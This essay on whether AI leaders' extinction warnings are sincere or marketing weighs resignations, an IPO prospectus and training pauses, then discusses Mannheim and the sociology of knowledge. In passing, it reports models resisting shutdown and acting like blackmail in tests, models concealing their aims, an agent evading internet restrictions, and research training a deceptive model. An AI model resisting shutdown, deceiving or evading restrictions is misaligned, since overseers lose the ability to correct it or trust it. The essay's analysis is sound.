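The disagreement among company leaders fits motivated belief better than it fits marketing. If people tend to believe what suits them, we would expect alarm at a company founded on safety, and calm at one that sells chips to everybody or gives its models away. If beliefs depended on evidence alone, well-informed leaders should agree more than they do. But selection could also produce this pattern, because people who were already worried founded Anthropic. The pattern counts against the calm of Huang and LeCun as much as against Dario Amodei's alarm.

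### Warnings and fundraising

In October 2024, while Anthropic was raising large sums, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty. His choice to write about AI's benefits at that time fits poorly with the idea that fear of extinction attracts investors.

A defender of the marketing explanation can reply, surely correctly, that hope attracts investors too. But if the theory counts both hopeful and frightening essays as sales pitches, the timing of either doesn't support it.

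The timing of warnings is a poor test of the marketing explanation, because Anthropic has seldom been far from a sale of shares. Its valuation was $61 billion in the middle of 2025 and $183 billion that November. By December it was raising money at a valuation of $300 billion, and on 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Amodei made several of his best-known warnings in these months. For example, Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that in September 2025 he put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. If a company raises money for nine months of the year, a warning made on a random day has a 75 per cent chance of falling during fundraising.

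Amodei gives a different reason for his timing. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he says he has wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as powerful systems have come closer. If so, his warnings should increase as AI systems become more capable. But Anthropic's valuation has risen too, so the record so far fits both his account and the marketing explanation. The two would make different predictions if investment in AI slumped for a year or two while the systems kept improving. If Amodei then fell silent, his stated reason would look doubtful.

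A better version of the marketing explanation doesn't depend on timing, because a reputation for safety can sell products all year round. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported in November 2025 that Amodei had centred Anthropic's brand on safety and transparency. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei himself said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster.

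Still, a business that buys an AI model wants to hear that the supplier can control it, and has no obvious reason to welcome a warning that the supplier's next model may kill people. The desire for a reputation for safety therefore explains why Anthropic publicizes its tests and safeguards better than it explains talk of extinction.

Serazio, who thinks the warnings help to sell AI, studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials show people using AI to organize a book club or write a fan letter. Investors are a different audience and may respond to different things, but if extinction were a strong selling point, we might expect some trace of it in the advertising.

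### People who gave something up

A costly signal is an act that demands too great a sacrifice from someone who does not hold the belief it expresses. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 looks like one. He left after four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. When the company floated ten weeks later, most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). He could not have known the share price when he resigned, but bankers were already discussing a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

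He also gained attention. His post had more than 115 million views by the day after he resigned, so resigning served him well if he wanted fame more than money. But we should judge his motive by what he could expect when he decided, and few resignations get that much attention. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) calls the safety resignation "a recognized genre", and mentions that the head of Anthropic's safeguards research had left in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril".

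Coxon still has OpenAI shares, and damage to Anthropic just before its flotation might help OpenAI, its main competitor. But he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wanted both to slow down, which seems unlikely to raise the value of his shares.

At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon why he had kept them. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and said that he liked money. NDTV adds that he would have given them away if he had thought this would change anything. After people mocked him online, he promised to donate the full value to AI safety organizations, but he hadn't named any organization when he spoke to Agence France-Presse on the day of the flotation (The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026)). Because the promise followed the mockery, it is weaker evidence of his priorities than an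 unprompted gift would have been.

But keeping the shares doesn't show that he was lying about the danger. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone by 2030 still has reason to want money in case it doesn't.

When Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, the company was asking departing employees to promise not to criticize it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although by his own account the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the condition, OpenAI removed it and he kept his shares. This doesn't weaken his refusal as evidence, because he had accepted the loss before he knew that OpenAI would drop the condition.

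His case is in one respect better evidence than Coxon's, because he made his decision before he had a large public audience. He later became well known as the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027* and now runs the AI Futures Project, a research group, so he now has a professional interest in alarm. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes his recent statement that an "intelligence explosion", or very rapid self-improvement by AI, will happen in 2027 "after all". He had previously moved his forecast later, which someone trying only to keep people frightened would have had little reason to do.

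Sacrifices like these are strong evidence that a belief is sincere, but they don't show where it came from, since people have died for religions that contradict each other.

Some people who have spoken out still work for the companies. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), posted that Coxon was right. Hubinger, who was worried about future systems rather than present ones, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

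State of AI rejects the theory that the resignation and Hubinger's reply were a stunt to promote the flotation. It argues that no underwriter would want such a headline just before a flotation, and that companies spend money to suppress messages of that kind. The investor David Sacks, who has long accused Anthropic of using fear for political advantage, responded to Coxon's claims by demanding that the flotation stop until someone had investigated them. If the company staged the episode, it took a considerable risk with a sale worth more than $80 billion.

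Later in September, the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research collected video testimonies from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reuters described them in a report carried by The Standard. The participants said that their fears were sincere and not marketing. Neel Nanda, a DeepMind research scientist, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI could lead to human extinction. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an OpenAI engineer, compared the companies to people racing each other blindfolded.

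That last assurance provides almost no evidence, because an insincere person would say the same. People criticized employers who could fire them or deny them promotion, which is more informative. Participants also complained that the companies celebrate staff who build new models more than staff who urge caution. If the companies wanted employees to spread alarm, we would expect the companies to reward it.

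The videos can't show how common such fears are. Palisade was looking for worried people, and someone who thinks the danger is nonsense had no reason to take part. Kokotajlo said many former colleagues had privately told him of their concerns since the break-in at Hugging Face in July, but worried colleagues are also the most likely to contact him.

All of this is better evidence about staff than about their leaders. A cynical chief executive could employ hundreds of sincerely frightened people, and might even attract them by talking about danger. Coxon joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety. He believes the leaders of both companies really want to develop AI safely and that competition is the problem, but he can report only how they seemed to him.

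### A warning required by law

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its flotation, which describes the company to potential investors. According to an Associated Press report in Mint, 93 of the document's 335 pages (about 28 per cent) were about risks. The rocket and AI company SpaceX had used 38 of more than 250 pages (at most 15 per cent) for risks in its own prospectus.

Besides catastrophic risks, the 93-page risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing covers the cost of computing power, dependence on a few customers, opposition to data centres and the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies commonly list a wide range of risks.

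In the sentence of its prospectus that attracted most attention, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that, without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reproduces the sentence in full. Anthropic therefore reported that some people have this fear, without saying whether its management shares it or how likely the danger is.

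The passage is weak evidence both for critics who might read it as advertising and for warners who might read it as a confession, because Anthropic had to disclose important risks to investors. A company that leaves out a serious risk may face lawsuits if the risk materializes, while including one that never materializes does it much less harm. By October, Hubinger had already said publicly that he put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent. A careful lawyer would have insisted on mentioning this whether the directors agreed with Hubinger, privately dismissed his view or had never considered it.

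Suppose there was a 98 per cent chance that the passage would appear if Anthropic's leaders believed in the danger, and a 95 per cent chance if they did not. A reader who was 50 per cent sure that the leaders believed in it before reading the prospectus should be 50.8 per cent sure afterwards. Leaving the passage out would have been much more informative, because the company would have been taking a legal risk to avoid the subject.

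The cautious wording is equally poor evidence that management privately doubts the danger, because lawyers write this way about everything. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a satirical draft of the risk section, had already imagined lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, the firm working on the listing, wondering how to put the end of civilization into the usual form. State of AI predicted in September that Anthropic would describe catastrophe as regulatory exposure, reputational damage and legal liability. It largely did, though it also used the word "existential".

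Other parts of the prospectus are more useful because they help a reader judge the danger without guessing what Amodei thinks. Anthropic disclosed that its models had tried to resist shutdown in tests and had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. Investors could sue if this were false, so the disclosure is good evidence that the tests produced these results. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also warns its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline, because the models have become better at concealing their aims.

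Anthropic had more freedom in the founders' letter to investors and the description of its business, where it presented itself as an organization founded largely to help the world avoid the dangers of AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) took the prospectus to suggest that Anthropic is best placed to deal with those dangers. No law required the company to describe itself so favourably, so the description is good evidence that it sees commercial value in its reputation for safety, but not evidence of whether the founders believe what they wrote.

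The warnings did not put investors off. They ordered about six times as many shares as were available. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and on 19 November the shares closed 17 per cent above that price, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Anthropic's share sale does not show that fear attracted the buyers. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, and that growth is reason enough to want the shares. An investor who cares only about money can also ignore the risk of extinction, because he would not survive to bear the loss. Smaller disasters would matter to him, since he could survive them and they could cost him money by leading to lawsuits and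 strict regulation.

Public warnings could also cost companies money in court. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Each time an executive says that AI could kill everyone, the coalition gets more evidence that the executive knew of the danger. Such lawsuits give a company that doesn't believe in the danger a reason to keep quiet about it.

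### Pauses and broken promises

Companies' actions may reveal more than their statements, because stopping work costs money. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In September it paused training again after one of its agents got past restrictions on internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set.

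These decisions are hard to explain if OpenAI regards all talk of danger as advertising. They are easier to explain if it feared lawsuits, regulators or another embarrassing break-in. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI took some risks from its models seriously, but not that its leaders were thinking of extinction.

Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new policy it would do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If the original promise was only marketing, we would expect Anthropic to drop it once keeping it looked expensive. But people who sincerely believed in the danger might also drop it if they decided that pausing while competitors continued would do no good.

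On the day of the flotation, Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would pace its training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and under human control (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He gave up little by saying this, and the earlier promise shows that such commitments can change. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value the shares less. If so, the founders accepted a real cost by choosing that legal form, though a modest one for a company worth over a trillion dollars.

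The companies have meanwhile kept building. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in September, the same month their leaders called for a slower pace. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceX's AI business, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded in November that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping.

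Anthropic withheld the most important evidence for that conclusion as proprietary. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence could have helped competitors speed up their own research. A company trying to impress investors had a reason to publish it. A company protecting its trade secrets had a reason to withhold it, and a company frightened of a race might withhold it too. The redaction therefore doesn't settle which motive Anthropic had, and it leaves outsiders less able to judge the danger for themselves.

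Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another interest-based explanation, that industry leaders called for a slowdown because they wanted to spend less on a race nobody can win. The warnings would then be a way to cut investment, whereas Marx and Jacobin describe them as a way to attract it. Anthropic's agreements to buy computing power are evidence against the cost-cutting explanation, at least for that company.

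### Comparing the three explanations

The table gives a rough estimate of how probable each observation would be if each explanation were true. The numbers are judgements, and readers who disagree can replace them with their own.

| Observation | Insincere marketing | Motivated belief | Evidence-driven belief | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, Wiener and Good warned before there was an AI industry | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Companies could adopt an old story, but a good argument is more likely to persuade people with nothing to sell |
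| Nvidia and Meta play the risk down while Anthropic warns of it | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | People who believe what suits them would disagree when their businesses differ |
| Amodei published a hopeful essay during fundraising in 2024, and warnings during later fundraising | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Anthropic was nearly always raising money, so the timing shows little |
| Staff gave up or risked money, or criticized companies they still worked for | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Cynical leaders may employ frightened staff, but would try to keep them quiet before a flotation |
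| Anthropic mentioned existential risk in its prospectus | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Its lawyers would have wanted the passage in any case |
| OpenAI paused training and held back a model | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Pauses are expensive, though a company might also pause to avoid lawsuits |
| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the companies kept building | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | A company breaks a promise more easily if it never believed in the danger |

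A reader who starts out thinking the three explanations equally likely can multiply the numbers in each column and compare the products. The result is a probability of about 9 per cent for insincere marketing, 54 per cent for motivated belief and 37 per cent for evidence-driven belief.

Insincere marketing gets a low probability mainly because of the evidence about staff. If she thinks a cynical company would be just as likely to have such employees as a sincere one, and so raises that likelihood from 0.2 to 0.5, the probability of insincere marketing rises to about 19 per cent, still the lowest of the three.

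The order of the other two explanations, motivated and evidence-driven belief, is much less secure. If she thinks they explain the disagreement between companies equally well and enters 0.5 for both, evidence-driven belief ranks higher. We should expect the order to be insecure, since most of the observations are about whether people mean what they say, and they do under both explanations.

Multiplying the numbers also assumes that the observations are independent once we know which explanation is right. They aren't entirely independent, because the break-in at Hugging Face influenced both the staff testimonies and OpenAI's pauses. The evidence should therefore change a reader's view less than the calculation suggests. The table is also a poor guide to any particular person, since Amodei may be sincere even if one of his colleagues is not.

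The most disputable number is the 0.4 in the last row, which is based on the assumption that people with good reason to fear catastrophe would probably have stopped building. If they would probably have carried on, and the number should be 0.7, the probability of evidence-driven belief rises from 37 to 51 per cent.

### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Cal Newport's objection was that people who think their product may destroy humanity are morally obliged to stop making it. The usual answer from inside the companies is the race argument, which goes roughly like this:

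1. Other developers will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. The world will be safer if a careful developer is among the leaders.
3. We are more careful than the developers who would replace us.
4. Therefore we should keep building, even though what we are building is dangerous.

Anthropic has argued along these lines since its early years. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described Anthropic's view that a company cannot lead on safety through theory alone and has to build advanced models. At the time, Hubinger was training a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, to deceive its users so that he could test whether standard methods would remove the deception. Researchers need a capable model for an experiment like this, but they don't necessarily need the most capable model in the world, or need to sell it.

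A person can consistently fear AI and build it. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe if her company stops. If it continues, she expects its safety research to reduce the risk by eight percentage points and the extra competition to add three. That makes the risk 20 per cent, so she continues. A critic may accept her other numbers but think the competition adds ten points, which makes the risk 27 per cent, and conclude that she should stop. Although they agree about how dangerous AI is, they disagree about how much her company speeds up the race.

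That disagreement is partly about facts. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) reports Coxon's argument that slowing the American companies would also slow China. He says that much of China's progress comes from copying American models, including by distillation, in which developers train one system to imitate another's answers. If he is right, the American companies are competing partly against progress that their own work makes possible. But he gave no measurements, and Chinese developers might find other ways to advance.

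Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind and took part in Palisade's project, rejects the idea that a company can slow down only if the others do. The companies are "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem", he told Reuters. "They could just stop unilaterally." Nobody disputes that they could, but the race argument is about whether the world would be safer if they did. Irving answers that someone doing something very dangerous should simply slow down.

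The race argument is plainly convenient for executives and researchers, because it implies that the right thing to do is also what makes them rich and puts them at the centre of events. Kokotajlo told Reuters that senior people at the companies have "convinced themselves that they are the good guys". Coxon thought that at Anthropic, "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

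There is also a logical reason to suspect that motives influenced its third step. If the leaders of three competing companies each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least two of them are wrong. An outsider can tell, without looking at any company's safety work, that most of them are wrong and that the error suits the leaders who make it.

One of the three could still be right, and the argument could be sound for that company even if its leaders accepted it because of their shares. Their confidence should carry little weight with anyone else, but outsiders can examine each step of the argument separately. They can compare the companies' safety tests, check how often competitors copy each other's precautions, and measure how quickly one company's advances appear in another's products.

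They can also check whether a company acts on the inconvenient parts of the argument. Someone who builds dangerous AI only because rivals would anyway should want a binding agreement that stops everyone. Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down fits this, although he risked little by making it while no agreement was in sight. Such a person should also try to go no faster than they must to keep up with rivals. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI, accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting to investors that it is their "competitive advantage". If the accusation is accurate, they are trying to do more than keep up.

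The policy Anthropic adopted in February allows a more direct test. It made pausing depend on having a significant lead, so the company could announce now how large a lead would be enough and who would measure it. If Anthropic then reached that lead without adequate safeguards and did not pause, the race argument could not have been its reason for continuing.

Some people find the argument for staying hard to dismiss even after they leave. Two months after resigning, Coxon did not rule out going back. He told his Stanford audience that he still wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more influence by staying to do safety research.

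## Does a general theory of interested belief refute itself?

The argument for continuing to build AI is convenient for the people who build it, but almost any opinion about AI is convenient for somebody. The theory that interest explains all of these opinions may also be convenient for the people who hold it, since it lets them believe that only they see the dispute clearly. If interest discredits everybody else's opinion, it seems to discredit theirs as well.

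The sociologist Karl Mannheim took up this problem in *Ideology and Utopia*, published in German in 1929. Political parties were using the theory of ideology against each other, and he wanted to turn it into a method for studying how all of them thought.

### From one biased claim to everyone's outlook

Mannheim started with the "particular" concept of ideology, in which a critic says that some interest made an opponent lie, or deceive himself, about a specific matter. Steve Eisman's charge that AI companies are manufacturing a crisis to get regulation is an example. The *Précis of Mannheim’s Ideology and Utopia* explains that such a critic may still share enough standards with his opponent to settle the question with him.

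A critic who uses the "total" concept rejects a group's whole outlook, including the concepts its members think with. He might say that software engineers see every difficulty as a problem for intelligence to solve, and so assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine could do anything. An engineer could not answer him by proving that she owns no shares, because he doesn't accuse her of having a financial motive. He reconstructs the outlook from fragments he finds in different people, none of whom need hold all of it, and says that it corresponds to their position in society.

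Mannheim thought Marxists had applied the total concept only to their opponents, tracing middle-class thought to the interests and position of the middle class while exempting their own theory. He called this the "special" form. Other parties then learned to analyze Marxism in the same way. Faragó's *Relativism in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2002) explains that in the "general" form, analysts have the courage to examine every point of view, including their own. E-International Relations' *Karl Mannheim’s Sociology of Political Knowledge* notes that Mannheim made an exception for the exact sciences. He thought social position shaped people's beliefs about history, politics and society, but not their belief that 2 × 2 = 4.

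### Mannheim's paradox

In *Ideology as a Cultural System*, the anthropologist Geertz called the resulting difficulty "Mannheim's Paradox". He wrote that it raised doubts about whether sociologists can be objective, much as Zeno's puzzle about Achilles and the tortoise had raised doubts about mathematical reasoning. He also described how people usually avoid the problem in practice: "I have a social philosophy; you have political opinions; he has an ideology."

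The paradox can be set out like this:

1. Social position shapes all thought about society.
2. A belief that social position has shaped is unjustified.
3. The claim in premise 1 is itself a thought about society.
4. Therefore social position has shaped that claim (from 1 and 3).
5. Therefore belief in that claim is unjustified (from 2 and 4).

Anyone who accepts all three premises has to admit that she has no good reason to accept the first. This is not a strict contradiction, because Mannheim's claim could be true even if nobody had good reason to believe it. "Every general statement is false," by contrast, is itself a general statement, so it would be false if it were true.

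Without premise 2, the argument does not refute the theory. A linguist who says that all languages change must say so in a language that changes, but this does not make her claim less credible. Similarly, a sociologist can admit that her position shaped her theory without admitting that the theory is unjustified.

Premise 2 is also false as it stands. In *A New Concept of Ideology?* (1930), a critique of Mannheim's book, the philosopher Max Horkheimer asked, "Why is the insight not just as situationally determined as the error?" A nurse may know from working on her ward that it has too few staff at night, while the hospital's director believes it has enough because he never visits after six. Social position shaped both beliefs, but it gave the nurse evidence and kept it from the director. A researcher at an AI company may likewise know about an alarming test result only because the company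 employs her.

Under a more plausible premise, a belief is unjustified if social position shaped it in a way that has no suitable connection with the truth. Debunking arguments use this condition. But premise 1 does not include it, so a theorist who wants to restore the paradox has to strengthen premise 1 to claim that social position shapes all thought about society in this way.

She therefore has to choose between the two versions of premise 1. She can safely apply the weak version to herself, but it discredits nobody. The strong version discredits her opponents, but it also leaves her with no reason to believe it. An interest-based explanation resembles the strong version because it attributes the belief to interests rather than evidence, so anyone who extends it to everybody's beliefs about society runs into the paradox.

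### Relationism

Mannheim denied that he was a relativist and called his position "relationism". He thought relativists accepted the modern discovery that historical thinking depends on the thinker's position, but kept an outdated standard that took 2 × 2 = 4 as the model for all knowledge. By that standard, anything that bore the mark of its author looked like mere opinion. Mannheim also accepted the discovery, but he rejected the standard and argued that people can still be right or wrong about claims that make sense only from a certain perspective.

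His example was a peasant's son who moves to the city. As a child he took the village's way of thinking for granted. After the move he sees it as one of several ways of thinking, and as belonging to a certain kind of life. He need not conclude that everything the villagers believe is false.

Relationism suits some claims about AI, such as whether a system is "safe enough" to release. That depends partly on who bears the risk and what they care about, so a founder and a parent may disagree even if neither ignores a fact. Relationism is much less helpful with the question of whether AI will kill everyone, because the answer is the same for both of them.

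The Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács thought Mannheim's relationism was only relativism under another name. *Ideology, Epistemology an Work* quotes his remark that the two differ about as much as a yellow devil and a green one, a comparison he took from Lenin. Seidel (2011) takes the distinction more seriously, describing it as an attempt to separate an incoherent relativism from a consistent relationism by giving "objectivity" two new meanings, one within a style of thought and one between styles. People who share a style can apply its rules, but people from different styles first have to find standards they both accept.

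Mannheim also needed a way to tell better outlooks from worse ones, and he proposed asking whether an outlook suits its age. He described a landowner who runs his estate as a capitalist business but still thinks of himself as a father to his labourers. Horkheimer replied that Mannheim could call this outlook outdated only by relying on an economic theory that says the estate really is capitalist. That theory has to be correct in the ordinary sense. If Mannheim defended it by saying that it suits the age, he would be arguing in a circle, because he needs the theory to find out what the age is like.

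Horkheimer argued that Mannheim also exempted his own view of history from his theory. Mannheim believed that changing outlooks belong to one meaningful process, through which humanity gradually comes to understand itself. But if every thinker has a limited standpoint, Mannheim had no special right to trust his impression that history has a meaning, and that impression might be a comforting myth.

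### Intellectuals without a class

Mannheim hoped that one group, which he called the "relatively unattached" or free-floating intellectuals, could bring the partial views together. They come from different classes but share an education, so he thought they could understand several outlooks without belonging wholly to any of them.

Lukács asked why these intellectuals' thinking was no longer tied to their situation, and why relationism did not apply to itself. Intellectuals also stand to gain from the theory that society needs intellectuals to interpret it. An academic with no AI shares may be freer than an executive to say what she thinks about the technology, but she still depends on colleagues, publishers and grants.

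Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, observed that the people most convinced they are free of prejudice are often the most prejudiced. Reynolds (2021), in *The Sociologist of Knowledge in the Positivism Dispute*, points out that Mannheim had said much the same about people who talk constantly of human freedom. Reynolds thinks that critics have oversimplified Mannheim's account of intellectuals, and that Mannheim's early work was mainly about how people learn to criticize their own position. On this reading, detachment is a skill people can learn, and a degree does not guarantee it.

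Researchers could test this more modest claim by checking whether people with such training are quicker to accept evidence against their own side. Even if they are, a trained critic could not answer an objection merely by mentioning her training, since the objection might concern a point on which the training had failed.

### An accusation against everyone

Horkheimer did not think the general form of the concept was an improvement. A critic using the particular concept can make a definite accusation that historians can investigate, for instance that a ruling class calls its wealth "earnings" to hide that it took the wealth by force. A critic using the total concept says only that an outlook "corresponds" to a social position, and no longer tries to explain how the position produced the outlook. Once the general form makes everybody's thought ideological, the word no longer distinguishes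 one belief from another. Horkheimer concluded that calling a belief ideological then meant only that it, like every human belief, was not eternal truth.

He also argued that the general theory undermines its own basis. A sociologist who says that social position shapes thought needs some account of what the positions are. Mannheim used terms such as "class society" and "bourgeoisie", which came partly from Marxism, but he also called Marxism ideological. If Mannheim gave up that account of social positions without replacing it, one reader could take "social position" to mean income while another took it to mean temperament.

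The philosopher Theodor Adorno, Horkheimer's colleague, made a similar complaint. The sociology of knowledge, he wrote, "calls everything into question and criticizes nothing". He and Horkheimer wanted to keep distinguishing real insight from ideology, which Adorno defined as socially necessary illusions that stop people from understanding the conditions they live in.

Mannheim could answer that Marxists were returning to the special form of the theory of ideology, in which critics examine everyone's thought except their own. This answer works against a Marxist who exempts his theory because it is Marxist, but not against one who defends each of his claims about wages, ownership and political power with evidence his opponents can check, because he has not asked for an exemption.

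Geertz noticed a similar loss of content in the theory that people's ideas are weapons in a struggle for advantage. He argued that its supporters' claims are implausible when they are specific and truisms when they are general. His example of a specific claim was that professional soldiers care about domestic policy mainly as a way to keep and enlarge the armed forces, which he thought unfair to soldiers. One of the truisms was that oil men have interests that make them political men too. The claim that everyone in AI has interests that "influence" their opinions is a truism of the same kind.

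Geertz's solution was a neutral concept of ideology that would let social scientists study how political ideas convey meaning before judging them. This would help a sociologist understand why people fear AI, but it would not help a critic show that they shouldn't, because describing a belief neutrally doesn't discredit it.

### Do some positions see better?

Standpoint theorists reply that some social positions are better than others for understanding society. Lukács made this claim for the working class, and feminist philosophers later argued along similar lines. A domestic servant, for example, has to understand her employers' life as well as her own, while they need to know very little about hers. Many standpoint theorists add that such a position provides only an opportunity for insight, which people have to work to gain.

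This directly rejects premise 2, since the right social position would make a belief better justified. Horkheimer's question about insight and error shows that the idea is not absurd, but it is hard to identify the right position. Members of a group argue in a circle if they rely on what they see from their own position to show that they see best, and any other group can do the same. Staff at AI companies could claim special insight because they use unreleased systems, and people wrongly refused a benefit by an automated system could claim it because they have lived with the consequences.

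The servant's argument need not be circular. If she can regularly predict her employers' actions and they cannot predict hers, an outsider can see that she understands the household better without first accepting that servants see best.

Such an argument also shows which subjects a position gives insight into. Workers who label violent images for an AI company know better than its executives what the job does to them, but they do not learn from the job whether a much more capable system would escape human control. A safety researcher may know more about control but very little about the labelling. If standpoint theory is limited to particular subjects in this way, each group can be well placed to judge its own subject, and neither can claim authority over the whole dispute.

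### The Strong Programme

David Bloor, a member of the Edinburgh group that studied the biometricians and the Mendelians, accepted that his theory applied to itself. In 1976 he set out four requirements for what he called the Strong Programme in the sociology of knowledge. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs, explain true beliefs as well as false ones (impartiality), use the same kinds of cause for both (symmetry), and apply the same explanations to sociology itself (reflexivity).

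Bloor also dropped Mannheim's exception for the exact sciences. According to Faragó, Bloor regarded mathematics and logic as collections of norms with the same status as a social institution. Bloor's symmetry, which concerns true and false beliefs, differs from the symmetry test, in which people apply to their own side the rule they use to discount their opponents' interested beliefs.

The programme avoids the paradox because it does not need premise 2. Suppose one thermometer works and another is stuck at 20 degrees. A physicist can explain both readings by the same kinds of cause, such as the expansion of a liquid and the friction in a tube. Her explanation does not discredit the working thermometer, and she can still find out that only the working one would have read differently in a colder room. Training, trust and ambition may likewise explain both sound and unsound beliefs. It is a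 further question whether a belief would have been different if the facts had been different.

For the same reason, nobody can use the programme alone to debunk a belief. A sociologist could completely explain, in social terms, why safety researchers fear catastrophe and why chip designers do not, without showing that either group is mistaken.

Bloor's position is harder to defend if he goes beyond method. Faragó reads his early work as holding that there are only beliefs about the world, and no knowledge in any stronger sense. It is then unclear what Bloor could mean by calling his programme correct. If he means that his colleagues accept it, a rival group that rejects it has an equal claim to being correct. The programme does not require this view of knowledge. In 1982 Bloor and Barry Barnes wrote that the credibility of every belief, true or false, needs explaining, and someone can accept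 that while thinking some beliefs have much better support. Faragó reports that from the mid-1990s Bloor seemed to accept a form of realism, and described how people select some observations as good evidence of how things really are.

### Local claims

A critic can also give up the general theory and make claims only about particular people and questions. One example is the finding that 29 of 31 reviewers with tobacco industry ties judged passive smoking harmless. The researchers who reported this were not among such reviewers, so they could discredit the reviewers without discrediting themselves.

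The restriction needs a better reason than convenience, since "everyone's judgement except mine" is also a restriction. The tobacco researchers had reason to single out those reviewers because there was evidence of industry ties and of an unusual pattern of conclusions. The same evidence about any other group would have justified the same suspicion.

Local claims about interest can reasonably support a broader one. If interest has affected reviewers, negotiators and debaters, it probably affects people who study interest too, since finding a bias can make a career. That is a reason to trust papers that report a bias somewhat less, as with company-funded drug trials, but not to ignore them.

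Agreement between people with different interests is informative, for instance when a drug company's competitor and a patient group reach the same conclusion about a trial. Such agreement can support a local claim even though the evidence for it also comes from people with interests.

### Popper's charge

Popper's main complaint about the sociology of knowledge was that its users never had to answer objections. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he called their method "socio-analysis", by analogy with psychoanalysis. A socio-analyst claims to know the hidden motives behind other people's opinions. When somebody objects to his theory, he attributes the objection to the objector's social position, and can even count it as further support for the theory.

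In 1961, at a meeting with Adorno in Tübingen, Popper illustrated the attitude with a story that Reynolds retells. An anthropologist sat silently through most of a conference on science and humanism, then said that he had been studying the discussion as a form of behaviour rather than following what people said. Nobody could argue with him, because he could treat every argument as more behaviour.

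The paradox gives a theorist a reason to abandon her theory, whereas explaining away critics prevents her from noticing such reasons. Explaining away critics is also a fault in how people use a theory of motives, and the theory itself may be testable. Someone who says that owning shares influences researchers' estimates of AI risk can test this and accept the result. If she dismisses an unwelcome result because of who paid for it, without examining the study, Popper's charge applies to her. It applies equally to sceptics who answer every warning by mentioning fundraising and to people who warn of the risk and think every sceptic is in denial.

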